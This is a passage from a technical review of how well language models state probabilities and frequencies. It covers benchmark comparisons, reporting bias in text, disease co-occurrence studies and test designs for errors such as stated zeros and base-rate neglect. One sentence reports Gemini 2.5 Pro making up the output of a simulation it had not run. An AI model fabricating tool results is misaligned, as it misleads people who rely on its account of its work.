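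Renda and colleagues found the same benefit. They combined five records with either o4-mini's answer or an almost flat prior, and the estimates that used o4-mini's answer were closer to the truth about 70 per cent of the time in all three domains. This includes job postings, where o4-mini's answer alone was usually less accurate than an estimate from five records. With 30 records, the estimates that used o4-mini's answer were still closer 71 per cent of the time for job postings and 82 per cent for company finances, but only 50 per cent for health.

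A flat prior is easy to beat, however. Zou and Liu used stronger baselines, several conventional priors that assume effects are probably small, with the data determining how small. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for regression coefficients, which describe how strongly each feature affects an outcome such as a house price. With 20 data points, the models' estimates clearly helped on one of four datasets, reducing the prediction error by about 6 per cent. They helped marginally on two and increased the average error on the fourth. On 18 further problems, the estimates helped in six and hurt in four.

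Their results also show how a tester can choose a bad α. The models' errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, prompt wordings and the two companies' models. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, so a tester who counted each answer as separate evidence would give the model about 20 times the weight it should have. The models' stated uncertainty was no better as a guide to choosing α. Using the data to set α is safer, for instance by choosing the value that best predicts the observed counts over many items. In Zou and Liu's experiments, a similar procedure reduced the harm from a wrong estimate by three quarters.

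### Tests on newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating Renda and colleagues' test on newer models. The table compares it with the other main studies. All the models in the table are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

| Study | Strongest models tested | Task | Baseline | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodman and colleagues | GPT-4 | Diagnoses in five cases | Clinicians | Absolute error |
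| Cruz and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B | Individual outcomes in a census | Trained classifiers | Ranking and calibration |
| Nafar and Venable | GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tables of eighty networks | Uniform guess | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Gong and Castro Fernandez | GPT-4o | Correlations | Uniform prior | Sign and absolute error |
| Plečko and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Shares of the US population | Uniform guess, base rate | Absolute error |
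| Renda and colleagues | o4-mini, Qwen3-235B | Averages and shares in subgroups | Five to thirty records | Absolute error and win rate |
| Nan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Individual risks | Other ways of asking | Ranking |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Population statistics | Always 50 per cent | Percentage error and win rate |
| Zou and Liu | Claude Opus 4.7 | Regression coefficients | Conventional priors | Prediction error |

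Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions, 100 each on personality traits, American health, health in different countries, and jobs. The health survey and Glassdoor data came from the same sources Renda and colleagues used. At the highest reasoning setting, the median error was 21 per cent of the true value for Gemini 3 Pro, 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37 per cent for GPT-5.2. The older GPT-4.1 was off by 39 per cent, and the smallest models by about 80 to 90 per cent. More capable models tend to be more accurate, but newer ones are not always better. In Woodrow and Piech's tests against human judgements, Claude Sonnet 4 consistently beat the newer GPT-5.2.

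Unanswered questions can distort comparisons between models. With little room for reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model answered only 11 per cent of the questions, with a median error of 6 per cent. When it had enough room to answer all of them, the error was 24 per cent. The few questions it answered at first were probably easier than the rest, which may be why its 6 per cent error was lower than any other model's. Models should be compared on the questions that all of them answered.

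For questions about percentages, Hobor and colleagues counted how often the models' answers were closer to the true figure than a fixed answer of 50 per cent. The models were closer on 89 per cent of the personality questions but only 61 per cent of those on American health. This baseline is much easier to beat for rare conditions. If the true rate is 10 per cent, any answer below 50 is closer, but if it is 60 per cent, only answers between 50 and 70 are. On the health questions, the models were closer 97.5 per cent of the time for rates below 20 per cent, but 58 per cent of the time for rates above 50 per cent. The same models would therefore have scored higher overall on a test with a larger share of rare conditions.

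The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Hobor and colleagues did not compare the models with small samples of records, so their results don't show whether newer models' estimates are better than estimates from five records, the level that Renda and colleagues found.

More reasoning has not reliably improved the estimates. Neither Hobor and colleagues nor Renda and colleagues found a consistent benefit from higher reasoning settings, and in Nafar and Venable's test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without reasoning. A model can work out a calculation by reasoning, but it can't deduce how many Americans have high blood pressure if it never learned anything relevant.

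Web search has not filled such gaps so far. GPT-4.1 scored zero on eleven of Plečko and colleagues' tasks, and still scored zero on all eleven with web access. In Hobor and colleagues' smaller experiment with search, median error rose by 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 140 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, and that change could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the exact statistics were not published anywhere, so the models found figures for a different group or year and used them instead of their own better estimates.

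## Frequency in text, in training data and in the world

The tests in the last section mostly compared models with surveys and records, which count people or events. Counts in text measure how often people write about something, which can be very different from how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared American crash statistics for 2006 with how often phrases such as "plane crash" occurred in about a trillion words of web text from that time. The last column below gives the number of mentions per crash.

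| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Many of these mentions must be about crashes in other years or repeat mentions of the same crash, so the ratios are rough. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the mentions that motorcycles crashed over a thousand times as often as planes.

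### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias and give two main reasons for it. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they will mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. They also prefer to write about what readers find interesting, which is why "murdered" occurs almost 17 times as often as "exhaled". Writers rarely report unusual things that readers would find uninteresting, such as a scratch on somebody's arm.

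The bias is just as strong in recent news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths from the 15 causes in the study, but got 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. According to Acisu (2025), the team counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times. Including single mentions, or using more than 200 other news sources, gave similar results.

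Text also omits ordinary properties of things. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are less likely to mention an object's colour if the object has one typical colour than if it comes in several. People who rely on language miss the same information. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

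Early language models amplified reporting bias, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, could partly overcome it for the typical colours of objects. Larger models may not overcome it in every case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), which studies models trained on images and captions, argues that colours are an easy case because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. Scenes from before a game and before an exam look nothing alike, and captions rarely contain such information about time.

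### The effect on a reference frequency

Suppose a share w of patients with A also have B. A doctor mentions B in the notes of a patient who has it with probability m₁, and in the notes of a patient who doesn't with probability m₀, usually to rule it out. If every patient has one note, the share of notes that mention B is

f = m₁w + m₀(1 − w).

In the invented example from the start, B affects 38 per cent of patients with A but appears in only 15 per cent of their notes. This would happen if doctors mentioned B for 39 per cent of the patients who had it and for no one else. A dangerous complication, C, might affect only 1 per cent of patients with A. If doctors mention it for 90 per cent of those patients and rule it out in writing for 20 per cent of the rest, C appears in about 21 per cent of the notes (0.009 + 0.198 = 0.207). Counting mentions would therefore make C look more common than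 B, although B is 38 times as common among patients.

More notes would narrow the interval around 0.21 but would not move it closer to 0.01. A tester also cannot apply one correction to the whole archive, because m₁ and m₀ differ from pair to pair.

Conditional frequencies have a further problem, because the condition affects what writers leave out. Gordon and Van Durme note that writers who call someone a Canadian citizen are unlikely to add that the person was born in Canada, but may well write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Writers are therefore most likely to omit the targets that go most naturally with a condition. Text also covers only some cases of the condition. The knowledge base Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

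A model can therefore fail a test against text because its answers fit the world. If it answers 0.38 for B and 0.01 for C, it is right about patients but wrong about the notes by 0.23 and 0.20. A model that answers 0.15 and 0.21 passes the test but would mislead anyone who asked about patients.

Wagner and Abend point out that a model's completions will match the probabilities of events only if the training text consists entirely of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the events occur. Stated probabilities depend less strictly on this, because text also contains statistics. A model could learn the right figure from a single article reporting that 38 per cent of patients with A have B, even if the frequency across thousands of case reports is different.

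### Diseases in training text, in models and in the population

Two studies from 2024 compared frequencies in training data, model output and real-world frequencies. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often keywords for 89 diseases appeared near keywords for gender and for racial or ethnic groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte training corpus. They then measured the probability models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaging over ten wordings. They also had official prevalence figures for 15 of the diseases. For each disease, they ranked the groups by count, by model output and, where available, by prevalence. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

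Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, usually agreed better with the counts than with prevalence (tau near zero). But they didn't follow the counts closely. They often ranked a different racial group first, and on gender the larger models followed the counts less than the smaller ones. Among models with other training data, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the highest tau with prevalence was 0.33 and the median was −0.05.

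Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack grounding in real prevalence. But their prevalence figures give the share of a group that has the disease, while the test sentences concern the share of patients who belong to the group. Suppose a disease affects 12 per cent of Native Americans and 8 per cent of white Americans. Native Americans are about 0.7 per cent of the population and white Americans about 58 per cent, so white patients outnumber Native American patients by more than fifty to one. A perfectly accurate model would rank white patients first, and the comparison would count this as an error. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models lack grounding in real prevalence.

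Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama for *Seeds of Stereotypes*. They compared the counts with American disease statistics and with example patients that GPT-4 had generated for an earlier study. Only 8 per cent of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 46 per cent referred to Black people, who are 12 per cent of the population, and 38 per cent to white people. They suggest, as one explanation, that writers tend to assume a patient is white and mention race mainly when the patient isn't, which would be reporting bias. Their search may also have counted "black" where it meant the colour.

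GPT-4's output was often more skewed than the text. For high blood pressure, the text slightly overrepresented Black patients, and GPT-4 massively overrepresented them. For tuberculosis, the text underrepresented Hispanic patients but GPT-4 overrepresented them, so simple co-occurrence can't explain its output. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the model may connect race with illness through something else, such as poverty. The method probably contributed too, because a model that writes one case at a time tends to choose the most likely patient every time, just as the models asked to flip a coin kept returning heads. GPT-4 might have given a much lower figure if asked directly what share of patients are Black.

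Both studies used models that are now old. Later work confirms that training text matters, but also shows that models can diverge from the frequencies in it. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports that the groups for which models prescribed too many or too few opioids varied with both the training corpus and the model's architecture. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often words appeared in the same sentence in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, and used the counts to predict which verb tense goes with which year. The smallest OLMo-2 model matched these predictions better than a random baseline did, but its lead halved after a second stage of training.

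In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated frequency in text from facts about the world more directly. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often. At each stage of training, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often the text had mentioned each country so far, which country came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They did the same for eight other comparisons, such as people's years of birth, and asked for both the larger and the smaller in each comparison.

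Early in training, the number of mentions best explained the choices of the largest OLMo-2 model in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where picking the more frequent name is usually wrong. On country area, the models later favoured the country in a particular position in the question. The two largest models eventually learned to use the true values, but the two smallest never did.

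Chan and colleagues also trained small models on text in which every country appeared about equally often. The early reliance on mentions was much weaker in these models, which is evidence that the frequencies in the text had caused it. However, choosing between two countries is simpler than stating a conditional probability, and a model might stop relying on counts in one task but not the other.

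### Diagnosis from counts alone

*Counting Clues* tests how well co-occurrence counts can answer medical exam questions without a language model choosing the answer. The researchers took 719 questions that describe a patient and offer five possible diagnoses. For each question, GPT-4o picked out five short clinical concepts, such as "double vision", and marked any that the text ruled out so that the method could ignore them. The researchers then used infini-gram to count how often each diagnosis d occurred in a training corpus, C(d), and how often it occurred within 1,000 tokens of each concept xᵢ, C(d,xᵢ).

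They combined the counts with naive Bayes, which treats the concepts as independent of each other once the diagnosis is known:

P(d|x₁, …, x_k) ∝ P(d) × P(x₁|d) × … × P(x_k|d).

They estimated P(d) as C(d)/N, where N is the number of tokens in the corpus, and P(xᵢ|d) as C(d,xᵢ)/C(d). C(d) therefore appears once on top and k times underneath. Taking logarithms, dropping what is the same for every diagnosis and adding 0.001 to avoid zeros gives the score

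S(d) = Σ ln(C(d,xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k − 1) ln(C(d) + 0.001).

One question describes a woman with double vision and muscle weakness that get worse with exercise. Polymyositis, a wrong answer, occurs 58,044 times in RedPajama and co-occurs with the five concepts 13,024, 225, 103, 3 and 0 times. These counts give it a score of 13.72 − 43.88 = −30.16. The right answer, myasthenia gravis, scores −25.69, which makes it almost 90 times as probable by this method.

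The researchers tested OLMo Instruct 7B, paired with its training corpus, Dolma, and LLaMA 65B, paired with RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate its training data. Guessing would get 20 per cent of the answers right.

| | Counts | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma and OLMo Instruct 7B | 46.7% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
| RedPajama and LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |

The combined method uses the model's answer if it is among the three highest-scoring diagnoses, and otherwise uses the top-scoring one. Its improvement was statistically significant only for LLaMA. On 639 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the method based on counts in Dolma got 52.7 per cent right and OLMo got 54.9 per cent.

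From these accuracies alone, we might guess that the models were simply using co-occurrence. But the counts and the model were often right about different questions, as the results for Dolma and OLMo show:

| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counts right | 24.8% | 21.9% |
| Counts wrong | 19.3% | 34.0% |

If OLMo's answers and the counts were unrelated, both would be right on 20.6 per cent of the questions (0.467 × 0.441). Both were right on 24.8 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17, and some of that may come from questions that are easy for any method. If OLMo had been repeating these counts, the overlap would have been far larger. Better counts might agree with OLMo more, since the search treated "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as unrelated.

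Agreement between the two was still useful. They chose the same answer on 38.3 per cent of the questions, and 64.7 per cent of those answers were right.

The study shows that counts can pick out a likely diagnosis, which requires only a good ranking, but the probabilities were poor. When the method gave its first choice a probability above 0.99, that choice was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Naive Bayes tends to give probabilities that are too extreme because it treats related symptoms, such as muscle weakness and difficulty climbing stairs, as separate evidence. Both language models are far behind current ones, so the similar accuracies are little evidence of how today's models would compare with counts.

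### Phrases, missing words and hospital records

In *Corpora and AI / LLMs* (2025), the linguist Mark Davies compared GPT-4o and Gemini with two large collections of English text. He asked each model for the five most frequent phrases that fit each of 30 patterns, such as "dark" followed by a noun. A phrase scored one point for each collection whose top five included it. The maximum score for a pattern was ten, or less where the two collections had different top fives. On the 16 patterns with more distinctive meanings, GPT-4o averaged 3.3 points and Gemini 4.4. For "dark", GPT-4o suggested night, sky, room, shadow and cloud, and scored no points. The most common phrases in one collection were dark side, dark hair, dark matter, dark eyes and dark ages.

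Davies then mixed the models' suggestions with the real phrases and asked the models to rank them. GPT-4o put dark side, dark matter and dark ages above everything it had suggested. He reports that the models usually ranked phrases well, though he shows rankings for only four patterns. This is encouraging for frequency tests, which supply the pairs instead of having the model generate them.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* uses people's sentence completions as the reference. At least 100 people had completed each of 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The share who gave a particular word is its cloze probability. Pythia assigned a token probability of only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people gave, but its probabilities were about equal to the cloze probabilities for words that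 nearly everyone or nearly no one gave.

The two numbers partly measure different things. People had to finish the sentence, while Pythia predicts whatever might come next in a document, which could be an adjective that doesn't finish it. Limiting the comparison to words that people gave reduces this problem, but Pythia's probabilities were still mostly too low.

The study also compared Pythia's predictions with counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. Their rank correlation was 0.48 with the counts and 0.38 with human answers. Larger models matched the counts less closely and human answers more closely, so a model could score worse on a test against word counts while getting better at predicting what people say.

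Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Interconnections Between Diseases*, measured how often 1,754 disease categories occurred together in the hospital records of 223,291 patients in MIMIC-IV. They also gave DeepSeek-V3, YandexGPT-5 and Qwen-3 each disease in turn and asked which others were likely to be in the same patient's record. The rank correlations between the models' answers and two measures of co-occurrence ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

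The researchers conclude that language models are of limited use for discovering new links between diseases. But the low correlations are poor evidence about how well the models would estimate P(B|A) if asked for a number. The researchers asked for a list, and a short list leaves nearly all pairs tied. If a model named exactly the ten diseases most strongly linked to each condition and treated the rest as equal, its correlation with a complete ranking would be only about 0.13. The prompt also did not specify which patients the records covered.

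### Scoring each answer against text and world

None of these studies asked a model about both text and world for the same pairs, which would show whether it can tell them apart. A tester could do this by choosing pairs with different frequencies in the two and asking two questions about each pair:

- Out of every 10,000 notes that mention A, how many also mention B?
- Out of every 10,000 patients with A, how many have B?

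The tester then scores both answers against both references. For the invented targets B and C, four kinds of model would answer as follows:

| | B in notes | B in patients | C in notes | C in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Distinguishes text from world | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Repeats the text | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Uses only the world | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
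| Always answers 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last model has no information about either target, yet its mean error against the notes is only 0.03, so on these two pairs it would appear to have learned the text frequencies. The test therefore needs pairs with a wide range of text frequencies, some higher than the frequency in the world and some lower. It also needs pairs where the two frequencies agree, to measure the model's accuracy when the choice of target doesn't matter.

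With enough pairs, the tester can use a regression like that of Chan and colleagues. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, the tester fits

L(q) = a + b L(f) + c L(w)

separately for each question, where q is the model's answer, f the frequency in text and w the frequency in the world. A model that repeats the text has b near 1 and c near 0 for both questions. One that distinguishes text from world has b near 1 for the question about notes and c near 1 for the question about patients. The constant a picks up a general tendency to answer too high or too low.

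If f and w rise and fall together, the regression can't show which one the model follows. Among countries, for example, number of mentions and area have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Picking pairs where f and w differ reduces this problem, but as with the strata, the tester should pick them using one half of the data and fit the regression on the other. Noise in one reference lowers its coefficient and can raise the other's, so a model may seem to follow frequencies in the world only because the text counts are less reliable.

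Both references must also give the probability of B given A for the same kind of patient. Otherwise the test will repeat the problem in *Cross-Care*, where a correct answer to one question counted as a wrong answer to its reverse.

If the training text is searchable, researchers can add the frequencies counted in it to the regression as a third term. This matters for hospital notes, where frequencies may differ from those in the training text as much as from those in the world. A model might give inaccurate probabilities for the notes because it learned frequencies from web pages, even if it understood that the question was about notes.

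The regression shows which frequencies the answers resemble, but not where the model learned them. Answers that follow w could come from published statistics, or from the model correcting for what writers leave out. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can compare pairs that have published figures with pairs that don't. Changing the training text, as Chan and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence but requires training new models. It can also change more than the frequencies. Chan and colleagues warn that choosing text to balance the mentions of countries may replace articles on American politics with articles about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

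## Recurring errors in stated probabilities

Some errors remain whichever frequency the tester scores against. For example, a model that answers only in multiples of 5 per cent will often be slightly wrong about both notes and patients. An average error hides such faults, but most leave a pattern in the answers that a tester can look for.

### Coarse and favoured numbers

Models use some numbers far more than others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick rate their confidence from 0 to 100, their answers cluster on round numbers. Wang and colleagues describe stated probabilities as biased towards common numbers, such as 10 or 75 per cent.

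To check whether a model rounds its probabilities, the tester can list the distinct answers and count how many are multiples of 0.05. To estimate the error this rounding causes, the tester can round each reference frequency to the nearest number the model uses and measure how much it changes. With multiples of 0.05 and evenly spread frequencies, the average change is only 0.0125. If a model's root-mean-square error is 0.10, removing the rounding would lower it to about 0.099. Rounding matters much more for rare pairs, since any frequency below 0.025 becomes zero.

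Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models to give finer estimates. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 10, 20 or 100 equal bins and gave each bin its own token. They turned each training label into a narrow bell curve over neighbouring bins and trained the model's token probabilities to match that curve. The final estimate is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the model gives 0.6 to the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.4 to the next one, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19.

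The training labels came from three sources:

- People had rated how likely one sentence was, given another.
- For sentence pairs without such ratings, four open models each reasoned about the pair and gave an estimate. If the estimates differed widely, another model scored the reasoning behind each, and better-scored estimates got more weight.
- Some items recorded only which of two statements was more likely. The training penalised the model for ranking them the wrong way round.

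The best-trained version, based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, prompted without this training, reached at most 0.70. The trained model picked the most plausible ending to a passage 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the better of the two prompted models. However, the training had used material from both of these datasets. On most other tests, the trained model did little or no better than the best untrained method.

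These scores measure ranking and correct choices, so they don't show whether the finer numbers match counted frequencies. Equal-width bins are also generally too coarse for rare pairs, since even the lowest of 100 bins has a midpoint of 0.005.

Changing the answer scale is a simpler remedy, but it can make the estimates worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) checked whether answers to probability problems repeated a number from the prompt. Smaller scales made such matches much rarer but increased the error. For example, 15 per cent becomes 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 7, so the model can't simply copy "15", but it has to do an extra conversion correctly.

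### Stated zeros

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always gave a probability of exactly zero to something unlikely. In one experiment, the prompt described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, before and after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. A second experiment used a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control.

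The likelihood ratio is the share for doctors divided by the share for nurses. It measures how strongly surgery suggests a doctor rather than a nurse, and it is infinite if the share for nurses is zero. The table shows how often the ratio was infinite, alongside human answers from an earlier study.

| | Doctor and nurse | Pilot and flight attendant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95.6% |
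| People | 34.7% | 24.4% |

Vitali and Banaji suggest that the models apply a rule, such as "nurses don't perform surgery", whereas people estimate a frequency. Some of the zeros may instead be tiny shares rounded down. The human answers may not have been more accurate. On average, people said that 16 per cent of nurses perform surgery, which seems far too high.

Even so, a zero is a more serious problem than an overestimate in a program that uses Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow with odds. The program starts with the odds of the disease and multiplies them by

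P(symptom|A) / P(symptom|not A)

for each symptom it finds, treating the symptoms as independent. In the archive, the odds of A are 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24. Suppose a patient has three symptoms that are each ten times as common with A as without it. The odds rise to 1,000/24, or about 42 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.98. A fourth symptom occurs in 0.2 per cent of patients with A and 2 per cent of the others. It should divide the odds by ten and lower the probability to 0.81.

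If the model states zero instead of 0.2 per cent for P(symptom|A), the odds of A fall to zero and stay there. A zero for P(symptom|not A) makes A certain. If the model gives the first kind of zero for one symptom and the second kind for another, the program has to multiply zero by infinity, which is undefined.

Many researchers set a minimum value to prevent this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) raises any stated probability below one in a million to that value. This avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make the estimate right. In the example, it would give A a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.81.

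The tester can use the counts to set a better minimum. Suppose a model states zero for 100 items with 400 notes each, and the tester finds 80 co-occurrences in those 40,000 notes. The mean frequency is 0.002, so the model's answers should have averaged 0.002. The tester can replace zeros on new items with this value. The same method works for answers of exactly 1.

Asking for several estimates at once also reduces the number of extreme answers. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them. The share of answers at the ends of the scale fell in all 15 combinations of model and settings, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most combinations, the averaged estimates also responded less to new information. In his other study, asking for weights raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 points.

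### Compression towards the middle

A model compresses frequencies if its answers are too high for rare pairs and too low for common ones. Random error near the ends of the scale and chance errors in the counts can each produce this pattern when the tester groups items by reference frequency.

Grouping items by answer gives a stricter test, because random error then makes the answers look too extreme rather than compressed. Suppose 100 items with a frequency of 0.05 all get an answer of 0.15, and 100 with a frequency of 0.60 all get 0.45. The low answers should have been lower and the high ones higher, which random error in the answers can't explain. For these items, α in the log-odds line described earlier is about 2.2, and any value clearly above 1 is evidence of real compression.

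Some compression is sensible when a model is uncertain, as with GPT-4o's estimates of correlations. If the model moves its answers towards the mean by the right amount, α is 1, although the answers look compressed when grouped by reference value. An α of 1 or less doesn't rule out compression, because random error may hide it.

The best evidence on recent models suggests that they don't compress their stated probabilities. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, created ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each item 30 times.

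The models rarely gave answers near the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 gave more of them than the others. The models mostly agreed with people on items that people considered very likely or very unlikely, and disagreed on the items in between. The human ratings were highly reproducible. When a new group rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages.

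But the study compared the models' answers with human ratings, not counted frequencies. People may avoid the ends of the scale even when they should use them, so the study can't show that the models' answers are too extreme. A frequency test could settle this if it included enough pairs with frequencies between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Confusing P(B|A) with P(A|B)

People often mistake a conditional probability for its reverse. *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) gives the example of a disease that affects 5 per cent of the population. A certain symptom occurs in 85 per cent of people who have the disease and 25 per cent of healthy people. Someone with the symptom has a 15 per cent chance of having the disease, but many people would answer 85 per cent. The paper reports a survey in which about 95 per cent of clinicians gave an answer close to the reverse probability.

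To detect this in a model, the tester can ask for both probabilities in separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The correct answers always satisfy

P(B|A) / P(A|B) = P(B) / P(A).

For the archive, this ratio is 0.09/0.04 = 2.25. The table shows what different errors would look like.

| | B given A | A given B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.15 | 0.067 | 2.25 |
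| The two swapped | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| One answer for both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Base rates only | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.25 |

As the last row shows, a model that ignores the condition and answers with the base rates gets the same ratio as a perfect model, so the tester also has to compare each answer with its reference frequency.

The archive pair is a weak test, because an ordinary error could easily turn 0.15 into 0.067. Pairs in which one concept is at least ten times as common as the other are better. If A appears in 1 per cent of notes, B in 20 per cent, and P(B|A) is 0.40, then P(A|B) is only 0.02. A model that gives 0.02 for P(B|A) has probably reversed the conditional.

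A tester who asks a model for P(B|A) and P(A|B) for many pairs of events can plot the logarithm of the model's P(B|A)/P(A|B) against the logarithm of P(B)/P(A). The slope is 1 if the model answers correctly, 0 if it always gives the same answer to both questions, and −1 if it always swaps the two answers. A slope of 0.5 could mean that the model swaps the answers for a quarter of the pairs or gives the same answer to both questions for half of them, so the tester should also look at individual pairs.

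There seems to be no published rate for this error in current language models. Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the necessary figures for the calculation it got right, so that result doesn't show what a model does when it has to supply the figures itself.

### Neglecting base rates

A person who answers 85 per cent in the disease example has also ignored how rare the disease is. A tester can check for this error separately by comparing conditions that differ only in their base rates. In the archive, A has a base rate of 0.04, and P(A|B) is 0.067. Suppose a rarer condition has a base rate of 0.004, and B again appears in 15 per cent of notes with the condition and 8.75 per cent of notes without it. The probability of this condition given B is 0.007. A model that neglects base rates would give about the same answer for both conditions, although one is about ten times as likely as the other.

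Exact matches of this kind are rare in a real corpus, but Bayes' rule also gives a test for unmatched pairs. In log-odds, the correct answer is

L(P(A|B)) = L(P(A)) + ln[P(B|A)/P(B|not A)].

The tester can therefore regress the log-odds of the model's answers on the two terms on the right, both calculated from the counts. Each coefficient should be 1. If the base-rate coefficient is below 1, the model gives the base rate too little weight.

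A low coefficient can also mean that the model hasn't learned the base rate. To distinguish the two explanations, the tester can repeat the question with the counted base rate in the prompt. If the coefficient rises to 1, the model lacked the base rate but could use it once it was supplied. The tester should also check that the model isn't repeating the supplied figure as its answer.

Older models neglected base rates they had been given. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made this error about as often as people, and earlier work in which the error became less common when the problem used counts, such as 10 in 1,000, instead of percentages.

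Newer models solve standard base-rate problems almost perfectly. Jhang wrote 20 scenarios in which a condition affected 1, 10 or 30 per cent of cases. In one version, a test detected 90 per cent of real cases and gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others, so the correct probability after a positive result was 8, 50 or 79 per cent. A model that ignored the base rate would answer 90 per cent each time. When asked for a single number, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made small errors, and their answers changed with the base rate almost exactly as they should.

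Smaller models had trouble when the same kind of information was part of a story. In a pilot with four stories, GPT-4o mini was off by 10.9 points on average and Qwen3-8B by 29.9. Asking GPT-4o mini to write a starting estimate and adjust it for the evidence reduced its error to 6.4 points. The sample was very small, and the errors could have come from poor arithmetic as well as from neglect.

Models seem to state much more accurate probabilities when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes and gave models the probability of each class, the rules for interpreting experiments, and the results. Without reasoning, newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too high or too low a probability. Their answers were nearly exact when they reasoned first. When the problem had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it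 had not run. Once it could execute code, it ran a real simulation and got close to the right answer.

All these problems supplied the base rates, but a frequency test usually doesn't, so a current model that gets P(A|B) wrong on one may simply have the wrong base rate.

### Wording, order and numbers in the prompt

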